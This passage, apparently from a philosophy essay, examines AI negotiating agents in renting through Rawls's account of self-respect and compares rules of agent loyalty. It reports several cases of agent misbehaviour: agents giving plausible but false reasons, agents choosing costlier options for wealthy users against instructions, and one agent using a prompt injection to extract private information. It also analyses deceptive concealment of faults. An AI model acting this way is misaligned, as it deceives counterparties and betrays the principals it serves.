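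An agent can similarly help a tenant who can't follow a thirty-page lease, or who freezes when a landlord starts shouting. It can explain the lease, point out that the deposit clause is unlawful, and put the tenant's case calmly. The tenant learns that they have claims which other people must answer, and becomes better able to press them, so both parts of self-respect benefit. An agent will also do this at any hour for someone who could never afford a solicitor. The worry about oligarchy also applies here, and may be greater, because a handful of companies decide what most agents will refuse to do.

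Pepper's argument is weaker as a defence of unrestricted loyalty because it is about access to things the law provides, such as the right to overtime pay. The law tolerates a lot of bluffing but doesn't provide it, and nobody becomes a second-class citizen because their agent refuses to lie. A tenant whose agent won't lie also isn't at a disadvantage if the same rule binds the landlord's agent.

Pepper also warns that if the law is the only limit on what lawyers do for clients, it is a poor one once lawyers come to see law as something to manipulate. They may treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. An agent that reasoned this way would hide the faulty boiler whenever the expected fine was less than the 100 a month that the fault would take off the rent. Unrestricted loyalty permits only what the law does not punish, but an agent that treats fines as a cost could easily exceed that limit.

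Pepper considers a moral dialogue between lawyer and client the most promising remedy. A landlord's agent could explain what a winter without heating would be like for the tenant, and ask whether the landlord wants to keep quiet. The landlord would still be free to decide, so the tenant would be protected only if the landlord was persuaded.

### Refusals without reasons

Suppose the landlord's agent tells the tenant only "Your application was unsuccessful". Because a home is a material interest, the duty of mutual respect requires a reason. The agent can usually give one without revealing confidential information. It could say that another applicant was able to move in sooner, or that the offer was too low, while keeping the landlord's limit private. Saying "You scored 41 out of 100" is hardly better than giving no reason, because it gives the tenant nothing to assess or dispute.

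Agents make it very easy to explain decisions, which removes the usual excuse for not doing so. But a language model can also produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. If the landlord rejected the tenant for having children and the agent blames the moving date, the message is polite but doesn't show the tenant respect. Meeting Rawls's demand for good faith therefore requires checking that the stated reason was the real one, perhaps by comparing the message with the instructions and records behind it.

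Rawls thought that institutions can express the respect people have for one another (§29), so what an agent writes could satisfy the duty even if a program can't respect anybody. A form letter that gives the reasons for a decision and explains how to challenge it shows that the people who designed the procedure took its readers seriously. Courtesies lose more when they are automated, because they are valuable as signs that somebody noticed. An agent may tell a tenant "So sorry to disappoint you!" without the landlord knowing that the tenant exists.

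Delegation can lead to outsiders being treated worse, even when nobody intends it. Pepper quotes the lawyer Charles Curtis, who observed that lawyers acting for clients behave worse towards outsiders than they would on their own behalf, and worse than the clients would be willing to behave. A landlord who would never shut the door in an applicant's face may be content with an agent that ignores forty applicants a day.

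How much an unexplained rejection hurts depends on the pattern it belongs to. Schemmel considers the case of Katie, a company director whose chairman ignores her in board meetings while praising everyone else. Before calling this a threat to her self-respect, Schemmel would ask whether she is the only woman on the board and how the chairman treats other women. Similarly, one unexplained rejection from an agent is an annoyance, but if agents explain their rejections to bankers and not to people on benefits, the people on benefits will have good reason to draw conclusions about how others see them.

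People may mind that an agent gives them no reason, or that they aren't dealing with a human being, and which bothers them more is an empirical question. The fairness ratings from Project Deal don't answer it, since people can think a price fair and still feel that nobody took any notice of them. An experiment could send applicants the same rejection, tell half of them that a person wrote it and half that an AI did, and add a reason for half of each group. If the reason accounted for most of the difference in how people felt, a rule requiring agents to give reasons could repair most of the harm. If people felt slighted by the AI even when it gave a reason, they would need a right to reach a human being.

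### Inferior agents as a mark of status

Rawls gives some reason to think that an agent that performs badly needn't damage its principal's self-respect. In §67 he distinguishes regret, which people feel at losing almost any good, from shame, which they feel at a blow to their self-respect. Lacking a possession is a reason for regret, while lacking an ability that people admire can be a reason for shame. Someone who haggles badly in person may feel ashamed, but if their agent haggles badly, they can blame the agent, much as drivers blame a slow car. That could be a relief for people who have always been bad at standing up for themselves, though they also can't take much pride in the agent's successes.

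The relief won't last if agents become public signs of status. For example, a letting website might put a gold badge beside tenants with premium agents, and landlords might answer those tenants first. The badge would be worth having only because other tenants lacked it, so tenants would be competing for standing in the way Rawls wanted to avoid. The participants in Project Deal didn't notice which model they had, but with a badge everyone could see who had a premium agent. Rawls's publicity condition doesn't require such badges.

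The effect on self-respect also depends on who assigns the agents. A tenant who buys a cheap agent is in roughly the same position as one who buys a cheap coat, and Rawls hoped that people who were secure as citizens wouldn't mind such things much. But if the government gave people on benefits a slower agent for their appeals than it gave everyone else, it would be publicly ranking citizens, which Rawls calls "humiliating and destructive of self-esteem" (§82). A housing office that answered letters from good agents and left the rest in a queue would have nearly the same effect, without anyone having decided to rank citizens. A public minimum agent should therefore have the same access to officials as any other agent, and preferably officials shouldn't be able to tell them apart.

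Rawls expected people to compare themselves mainly with others in similar positions, so that large differences elsewhere would trouble them less (§81). Agents could either encourage or discourage comparisons between people in different positions. Every bargain sets one person's agent against another's, which invites comparison. But a landlord and tenant whose agents bargain for them may never meet, so the tenant would see less of the landlord's wealth.

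### Relying on an agent

People who never negotiate may come to doubt that they can. Whether this damages their self-respect depends partly on what they want from life. Rawls says that people who don't try to be musicians feel no shame at having no musical ability (§67). Similarly, most tenants want a home and aren't trying to become known as good negotiators. The damage would be greater for a market trader or a union organiser who takes pride in bargaining well.

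Confidence can also rest on outside help. People who depend on a train are rightly confident of getting to work. Suppose a tenant has a 60 per cent chance of recovering a disputed deposit unaided and a 95 per cent chance with an agent. After some years of relying on the agent, the tenant's unaided chance has dropped to 40 per cent, and the agent is unavailable one time in ten. The overall chance is still about 90 per cent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40), so the tenant has good grounds for more confidence than before. But whenever the agent is unavailable, the tenant is worse off than at the start, and the company that provides the agent can cause this by raising its prices or closing the account.

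In the later die-roll experiments on delegation, most participants preferred to do the task themselves next time, which is a small reason to doubt that people come to rely on agents automatically. But reporting a die roll takes no skill, and the preference may weaken when doing the task themselves means spending an hour on the phone with a landlord. To learn how reliance affects confidence, researchers would need to ask people how capable they feel before they get an agent, after months of using it, and again after it is taken away. They would also need to test how well those people then negotiate, to learn whether those who lost confidence also lost skill and need practice, or only need reassurance.

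The philosopher Thomas Hill described a different kind of damage in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). His Deferential Wife gives way to her husband about where they live and whom they invite, and thinks this is a wife's proper role. Hill considers her servile because she fails to understand, or to value properly, her own moral rights. He does not object to devotion as such.

By that standard, using an agent isn't servile. A tenant who tells an agent to fight for the deposit knows they have a right to it. The danger comes when the agent decides which claims are worth making. If it drops every dispute worth less than 50 without telling the tenant, they may never learn how often landlords owe them money, and may eventually stop thinking of such sums as theirs to claim. An agent can avoid this by saying "You are owed 45, but I would let it go. Do you agree?" The tenant may well agree, but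 will still know they had a right to the money.

A tenant who never hears about the 45 may be content. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes a subjective view, on which people respect themselves if they value themselves by their own standards, from an objective view, on which some attitudes show self-respect whatever the person's standards. Hill's criticism of the Deferential Wife makes sense only on the objective view, because she meets her own standards. Legislators can require agents to tell people what they are entitled to, and let people decide how much to insist on it, without settling which view is right.

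Agents pose a similar risk to people's choice of goals. Crego notes that someone who doubts every choice they make may end up doubting their capacity to choose at all. An agent that finds a flat near the nursing college helps the tenant carry out a plan, but one that keeps suggesting cheaper cities and easier careers may leave the tenant less sure that the plan was ever good.

### The three rules and the two parts of self-respect

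Under unrestricted loyalty, everyone knows that the public rules allow other people's agents to mislead them for profit, which makes it hard to have a secure sense of their own worth. Rawls says that treating people as ends means giving up gains that don't contribute to everyone's expectations (§29). A landlord who collects an extra 100 a month by hiding a fault has made such a gain. The rule also undermines the duty to give reasons, because the tenant has to treat every reason as a possible trick.

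The best defence of a public rule allowing landlords' agents to lie is that a lie is no insult when everyone expects it. Poker players don't feel demeaned when an opponent bluffs, and the rule might make renting a home a similar game. This defence has some force for bluffs about the lowest rent a landlord will accept. It has very little for lies about the boiler, because tenants have to live somewhere, whereas poker players choose to play and can leave.

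Unrestricted loyalty may support the second part of self-respect, because having a ruthless advocate can make people feel more capable. But the same people have to deal with other people's agents and plan around what those agents tell them, which may be false. The nurse who moved to a new city for a warm flat near the hospital can't carry out that plan if the flat is cold, however hard the nurse's own agent bargained over the rent.

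Bounded loyalty does better on both counts. The tenant can believe what the landlord's agent says and plan accordingly, and still has an advocate of their own. But bounded loyalty forbids deceit without requiring reasons, so an agent could comply fully while never explaining its refusals. To meet Rawls's duty of mutual respect, it must also require agents to give true reasons, in general terms if necessary, whenever they refuse something important. Anthropic's instruction that Claude be considerate towards the other side supports giving reasons, but it is less definite than a right to an explanation.

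A shared agent is designed to show both sides equal concern, and it can always give its rule of division as a reason. But people lose having someone on their side. Pepper cites a remark by the law professor Albert Alschuler that if lawyers became as loyal to opponents and the public as to their clients, the clients would no longer have lawyers, only a series of judges. A confident tenant may not mind, but one who already doubts that their claims deserve a hearing may report a limit of 1,800 simply because the agent asked, without mentioning the damp or the night shifts. The shared agent would then divide the gain fairly between someone who had stated their whole case and someone who hadn't. Giving each side a private adviser before they report their figures would help, as would a right to challenge the result.

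## Knowing that every counterparty's agent works against you

In one week a person might rent a flat, ask for a raise and dispute a phone bill, and each time face an agent working for the other side. If this happens to everyone and everyone knows it, the publicity condition requires people to take that knowledge into account when they choose a rule for agents. The rule therefore can't depend on tenants mistaking the landlord's friendly assistant for a neutral guide.

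Whether people could accept such a rule depends on what "works against you" means.

### What an opposing agent may do

The mildest form of opposition is seeking a better price. The landlord's agent seeks 1,790 a month, the tenant wants to pay 1,410, and neither hides it. An agent may also withhold help, such as by not mentioning that a similar flat upstairs will be free next month at a lower rent. It may exploit the tenant's ignorance by charging full rent for a flat with a failing boiler. It may also deceive the tenant by inventing a minimum rent or by making the true but misleading remark about the boiler's March service.

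Common knowledge hardly affects the first practice, since people already assume that a landlord wants more money. A tenant who knows that the landlord's agent won't volunteer help can easily have their own agent search the listings. Knowing that agents exploit ignorance is much less useful, because the tenant would have to check the boiler, the wiring, the drains and the neighbours. If agents also deceive, the tenant can't rely on the answers of the landlord's agent to shorten that list.

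One way to test these practices is to imagine the landlord admitting to them. If the landlord says "I want as much rent as I can get", the tenant can reply "I want to pay as little as I can". The tenant can also accept "I won't find you a cheaper flat", since the tenant doesn't plan to find the landlord a richer tenant. But "I will charge you for whatever you fail to notice" is a bad deal for the tenant even if both sides may do it, because a landlord who has owned the boiler for years knows much more about it than a tenant who has seen it for two minutes.

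People in the original position don't know which side of a deal they will be on. They would lose little by allowing agents to seek a better price and withhold help, and would gain an advocate of their own. But exploitation and deceit put whoever knows less at the mercy of whoever knows more.

Bounded loyalty also lets an agent withhold help but not exploit ignorance, though the two can be hard to tell apart. Silence about the boiler's condition would exploit the tenant's ignorance, because the boiler is part of what the tenant pays for and only the landlord knows its condition. The landlord's agent can stay silent about the flat upstairs, which is not part of the deal and which anyone can look up. The case is harder if the landlord hasn't advertised that flat yet, but silence still seems acceptable because the tenant gets everything they are paying for.

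### Opposing lawyers

People who go to court expect the other side's lawyer to be against them, and most accept this. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), David Luban examined what he called the adversary system excuse, the claim that because the system needs a partisan on each side, lawyers may do things for clients that would otherwise be wrong. Luban argued that the excuse holds only if the lawyer's duty requires the act, the role requires the duty, the institution requires the role, and the institution is good.

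Luban found the last step weak for civil trials. He saw little evidence that partisan trials find the truth or protect rights better than the alternatives, so the best case for them is that they do about as well and would be hard to replace. That is a reason to keep the system, but it is too weak to excuse a lawyer who helps a client do something seriously wrong. He thought the excuse was much stronger for criminal defence, where the advocate protects one person against the state.

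When a landlord's agent hides a fault in the boiler, the excuse fails earlier, at the second step, because the agent's role doesn't require a duty to hide faults. Many human letting agents represent landlords well without hiding faults.

Even the modest defence of civil trials relies on safeguards that private bargaining lacks. If the landlord and the tenant went to court over the heating, the tenant's lawyer could demand the engineer's report and question the engineer under oath. Rules of evidence would limit what either side could put forward, and an impartial judge would decide whether the remark about March was misleading. These safeguards can correct for each lawyer's partisanship. When two agents settle a rent in three seconds, the tenant's agent never sees the engineer's report.

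The lack of a judge is a bigger problem when the harm comes from many dealings at once. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach anyone with the authority to fix it. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If a tenant's agent and a landlord's agent ran on different platforms, the tenant could complain to both platforms but would have to sue to get a ruling, even over 50 a month.

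The tenant also can't assume that their own agent is loyal. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments on 13 agents that chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for users. Eight systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even though the requests were identical. Some did so even when the user had told them to find the cheapest option, and they could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task. More capable models were no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. These agents chose more expensive options without being fooled by a seller. A defence of opposing agents that relies on everyone having a loyal one therefore works only if that loyalty is secured.

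Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) examines what a role can excuse. One example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and later beheaded him for the Revolution. Sanson could say that he was only doing his job, but Applbaum argues that when an act is redescribed in the language of a profession, the original description still applies. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false has deceived the jury, even if other lawyers call it advocacy. Roles can still permit acts that would otherwise be wrong, but the people subjected to those acts must have reason to accept the practice. A tenant has reason to accept hard bargaining, since the tenant's own agent bargains hard too, but it is difficult to think of a reason for the tenant to accept what happens in the boiler case.

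### The consultation with law firms

Anthropic has reportedly been consulting lawyers to understand how they press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The Financial Times published the original report in October 2026, and *‘The Art of the AI Deal’* (Parekh, 2026) gives its headline as "Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals". *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the same report, says that two people with knowledge of the matter described the talks.

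According to Colliander, one idea was for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Parekh adds that the company was exploring "negotiation norms" for agents whose goals conflict.

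Anthropic declined to comment, so the account depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the company's public statements. In April Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". A September report compared agents with stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client, and suggested that agents might need something like a licensing exam, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

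Lawyers are only partly a good model for Anthropic. They know how to keep a client's secrets without lying, and when to go back for instructions. But their professional rules allow false statements about what a client would settle for, and Claude's constitution does not. If Anthropic copied all of lawyers' bargaining habits, the tenant might end up with a less honest counterparty than before.

The signed document could help both sides if the counterparty is allowed to see it. It could show the tenant that the agent has authority to let the flat and must disclose known faults, without revealing the lowest rent the landlord would accept. A landlord who has signed a duty to disclose faults can't easily blame the software afterwards. The protection would depend on which terms Anthropic refused to let principals write, because a landlord could otherwise sign a document that permits the agent to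 mislead.

### Poker

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), the writer Albert Carr compared business to poker. Poker players don't blame each other for bluffing, because everyone expects it. Carr thought executives who bluff in negotiations shouldn't be blamed either, nor even an older job-seeker who understates his age. But poker players may not mark the cards, and Carr thought people in business likewise had to stay within the law.

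Carr's argument is probably the best defence of unrestricted loyalty here, because it treats common knowledge as the solution. If everyone knows that agents invent minimum rents, "The landlord won't go below 1,700" becomes a move in a game, and a tenant who takes it literally has misunderstood it. Thomas Carson's *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993) defends the narrower view that people may usually misstate their negotiating position when they have good reason to think the other side is doing the same. A public rule of unrestricted loyalty would give everyone that reason.

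A bluff has to fool someone to succeed, and bluffs succeed in poker even though everyone knows the rules allow them. A player who folds a better hand was wrong about the cards but has no complaint. The bluff is acceptable because that player chose to play, could afford the stake, and will have the same chance to bluff in the next hand.

Renting a flat has none of these features. Daryl Koehn, in *Business and Game-Playing* (1997), argued that business is unlike a game in the most important respects. The difference that matters to a tenant is that nobody can opt out of housing. The roles don't rotate either, so in the next negotiation the landlord will still be the one who knows about the boiler. Carr's case holds up best for bluffing over the rent, because the tenant can bluff about their budget in return, but the tenant has no comparable information to withhold in exchange for the landlord's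 silence about the boiler.

A letting website could give people a real choice by running two markets, one where agents may bluff and one where they may not. If the no-bluffing market had enough flats, tenants who entered the bluffing market would have consented in roughly the way poker players do. But landlords with sound boilers would have little reason to list where nobody believed them, and tenants would suspect the landlords who stayed, so people might well abandon the bluffing market.

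### Competition within rules

Markets are the most familiar practice in which people openly work against each other. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Joseph Heath argues that firms may pursue profit at their rivals' expense because competition pushes prices towards a level at which resources go where people want them. He thinks this justification also limits what firms may do, so they shouldn't profit from market failures even when doing so is legal, since the law is too blunt to catch every case. Among other things, Heath would have firms compete through price and quality and reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know.

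Hiding the boiler fails this standard because the landlord profits from the tenant's ignorance rather than from offering a better flat. Heath's rules are close to bounded loyalty. They also serve as a reply to Carr, who treated the law as the only limit on the game.

Heath's argument supports opposition between rivals better than opposition between the two sides of a deal. If another landlord offers an identical flat at 1,500, the tenant won't pay more than 1,500 for this one. The agents then have 100 a month to bargain over instead of 400, and a cunning agent is worth much less to either side. When there is only one suitable flat, the landlord's agent may still win a high rent, but without the competition that Heath's defence relies on.

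Some sellers don't want that competition. Doctorow (2026), in *Agents vs ecommerce*, writes that online shops are blocking shopping agents in large numbers. He argues that this is partly because many shops profit from hidden fees and personalised prices, which an agent comparing offers would expose. Shops also block agents, he says, because agents let shoppers cheat, for instance by endlessly renewing a temporary hold on a second-hand item so that nobody else can buy it. That trick is an example of what unrestricted loyalty permits where no law forbids it, and it harms other shoppers as well as the seller.

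In an interview with Kern (2026) for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Zach Shefska accepts that a car dealer may check that a buyer's agent is authorised. But if the dealer would give a human shopper a written price, he thinks it needs a compelling reason to refuse the shopper's agent. Shefska has an obvious commercial interest in this view, because his company, CarEdge, sells AI negotiation to car buyers. The principle still seems right under bounded loyalty, because the dealer then has nothing to fear from a buyer's agent except that the customer will be well informed.

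### Hussain's objection and private society

Someone could accept all these limits and still find the resulting society unattractive. In *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020), the philosopher Waheed Hussain objects to institutions that let people secure something important only by acting in ways that shut others out of it. His main worry is that these institutions estrange people from each other, rather than that they are unfair or wasteful. He thinks members of a political community should care about each other's important interests, but these institutions require them to disregard those interests to get by, and would still do so if the contest were fairer.

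Suppose two families want the only affordable flat near the hospital, and one family's agent wins it by offering 20 more in rent. Both agents are honest, so the losing family can't complain of deceit. But the winners got their home by keeping the other family out, and their agent made sure they never had to think about this. None of the three rules helps the losing family, because all three cover only the landlord and the tenant. Even a shared agent divides the gain only between those two.

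In §79 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes and rejects a whole society of this kind, which he calls *private society*. Its members have private aims that compete or have nothing to do with each other. They see taking part in institutions as a burden and value them only as means to those aims. Bargaining power and strategic position largely determine who gets what. The result may happen to be fair, but since nobody is moved by a desire to act justly, fair arrangements normally need penalties to survive.

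A world of loyal agents looks uncomfortably like a private society. Companies offer agents as an escape from the burden of dealing with landlords and phone companies. Under unrestricted loyalty the resemblance is close to complete, since the terms depend on cunning and only the law restrains anybody. Bounded loyalty adds a requirement of honesty, but people could comply with it purely to avoid fines and still live in a private society.

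Rawls also offers a basis for a reply, because he didn't think that competition alone makes a society private. Players in a game each want to win, but they can also share the aim of a good play of the game, which requires fair play and fairly even sides. By contrast, Grant and Lee both wanted Richmond in the American Civil War, but this gave them no common purpose. Competitors can therefore still be partners if the competition is part of a scheme they all value.

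The comparison with a game only partly fits rent negotiations. Hardly anyone rents a flat because they enjoy bargaining, agents do the negotiating, and Project Deal showed how uneven the sides can be. A landlord and a tenant would have to share an aim for the scheme around the bargaining. Both could want a town where people find homes on honest terms, and take some satisfaction in it, but only if they had good grounds to think the scheme was just. The earlier demands on housing support, taxes and access to agents therefore apply here too.

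A second reply is that people can respect each other even while they oppose each other in a deal. The landlord's agent can hold out for 1,650 and still disclose the boiler's condition and give an honest reason for turning an applicant down. On this view, the landlord and the tenant oppose each other over the price and little else, so they can sit on the same school committee the next evening without either having reason to be ashamed.

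This is convincing when the stakes are modest. It is less convincing for the family that lost the flat, because a courteous message doesn't give them somewhere to live. Hussain's objection is strongest where losing means going without something people need, and the remedy there is to make losing less serious, for example with emergency housing or more flats. The remaining competition looks more like a game once everyone's basic needs are secure, but until then, people who care about their fellow citizens have reason to object even to perfectly honest agents.

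### How people treat a counterparty's agent

So far there is more evidence on how people react to a counterparty's use of AI than on how they react to that AI's loyalties. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), by Fabian Dvorak, Regina Stumpf and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which 3,552 people played two-person economic games. When participants knew that ChatGPT had taken over the other player's decision, they behaved less fairly, trusted less and cooperated less. They showed no such reaction when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine.

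That result is awkward for publicity, because it suggests that people trust each other less when agents are used openly than when they are unsure whether an agent is involved. Many participants were also willing to delegate to ChatGPT themselves, especially when the other player wouldn't find out. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported a similar pattern outside bargaining. Across 13 experiments, people who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less than people who didn't disclose it.

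Neither study shows that people object to an agent because it works for the other side. Participants may have reacted to the machine, or to the other person not bothering to decide. A published rule might restore some of the trust, since players who know the agent is forbidden to lie have less to fear from it. An experimenter could test this by telling one group that the other side's agent follows bounded loyalty, telling another that it is allowed to mislead them, and comparing how the two groups treat it.

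People seem relaxed about opposing agents when little depends on the outcome. After Project Deal, 46 per cent of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for a service like it. But they were trading with colleagues, and one told Claude to be nice for that reason, so some of the restraint came from relationships that a tenant doesn't have with an unknown landlord.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the sequel, had employees in six offices send agents to trade books. According to Colliander, 201 people took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and half were also told to see that everyone got a book they liked. Ruthlessness improved results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus improved them about six times as much. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their own principals, which hurt people more than other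 agents' ruthlessness did. After a five-minute chat, an agent could tell which of two books its principal would prefer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Much larger simulations suggest that ruthlessness may not give agents an advantage. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, over rental and employment contracts among other things. Colliander reports that warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. That should make principals less keen on unrestricted loyalty, but a warm agent can still be dishonest. One agent in the study tried to extract the other side's private information with a prompt injection, a message containing hidden instructions for the model that reads it, and an agent could do the same while sounding kind.

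### The flat with everything about the rule known

We can now compare the three rules when everyone is fully informed about them. As before, the landlord will accept 1,400 or more, and the tenant would pay up to 1,800 for the flat with a sound boiler or 1,700 with a faulty one. Suppose one boiler in five is faulty, everybody knows this, and the agents are equally good and split the gain evenly.

**Unrestricted loyalty.** The tenant can't believe what the landlord's agent says about the boiler, so they will pay at most the average, 0.8 × 1,800 + 0.2 × 1,700 = 1,780. An even split gives a rent of 1,590 for every flat. If agents disclosed faults, flats with sound boilers would fetch 1,600 and the others 1,550. A landlord with a faulty boiler therefore gains 40 a month from being allowed to hide the fault, while a landlord with a sound one loses 10. Since there are four sound boilers for every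 faulty one, the average gain to landlords is zero.

Once everyone knows about the permission to deceive, it does not benefit landlords as a group. It moves money from landlords with sound boilers to landlords with faulty ones. It also makes tenants' gains depend more on luck, because a tenant in a flat with a faulty boiler gains 110 a month instead of 150 and discovers the fault in January.

Landlords with sound boilers will want to prove it. If an engineer's certificate costs 8 a month, one of them can buy it, charge 1,600 and come out 2 ahead. Once they all do this, tenants assume that a flat without a certificate has a faulty boiler and offer less, so every landlord with a sound boiler needs one. Rents end up the same as they would with disclosure, but four landlords in five pay 8 a month to prove what an honest agent could have told the tenant for free. The tenant is still not protected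 against facts that no engineer can certify, such as the landlord's plan to sell the building in spring.

The tenant could perhaps accept this as common knowledge for the invented floor, which both sides can ignore. For the boiler, the tenant would be accepting extra risk, and landlords extra cost, in exchange for a permission that gains landlords nothing on average.

Under bounded loyalty, the landlord's agent says that the boiler is failing and asks for 1,700. The tenant's agent offers 1,450. Neither agent will discuss its client's limit. If the agents are equally matched, the rent settles at 1,550. Nobody needs a certificate, and the tenant can plan for a cold flat or ask for a repair. The tenant knows that the landlord's agent wanted more rent and would not have mentioned the cheaper flat upstairs. If the tenant asks about other flats, that agent may refuse to answer but may not say there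 are none.

The tenant still has to accept that a better agent might have got the flat for 1,520. The landlord might also have done better with a better agent, and each can tell the other openly how their agent behaves. People accept this kind of opposition from a rival bidder, but it is harder to accept if the same people always have the weaker agent or if losing the flat means having nowhere to live.

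When both principals share an agent, it works against neither of them, but each still has a reason to skew the figures they report in their own favour. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far such exaggeration goes.

Ignoring the boiler, suppose landlords' floors and tenants' limits are each spread evenly between 1,200 and 2,000, and each side knows this but not the other's figure. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's best-known solution, the landlord reports about 1,533 and the tenant about 1,667. The exaggerations cancel out and the rent is still 1,600. But when a tenant's limit is less than 200 above a landlord's floor, the exaggerations prevent a deal that would have helped both. Across all pairs, about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost.

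A tenant could easily accept the shared agent's rule because it treats both sides alike and discloses the boiler, but it is harder to accept that honest people do worse under it. If the tenant truthfully reports 1,800 and the landlord reports 1,533, the rent is 1,667, and the tenant pays an extra 67 a month for being candid. Bounded loyalty avoids this by letting people keep their limits private without lying about them.

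A better formula wouldn't eliminate lost deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile, no rule that both would willingly accept can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. Their proof covers both a shared agent who asks for the principals' limits and two honest agents who keep those limits private, so under either rule some tenants will lose a flat they could have had.
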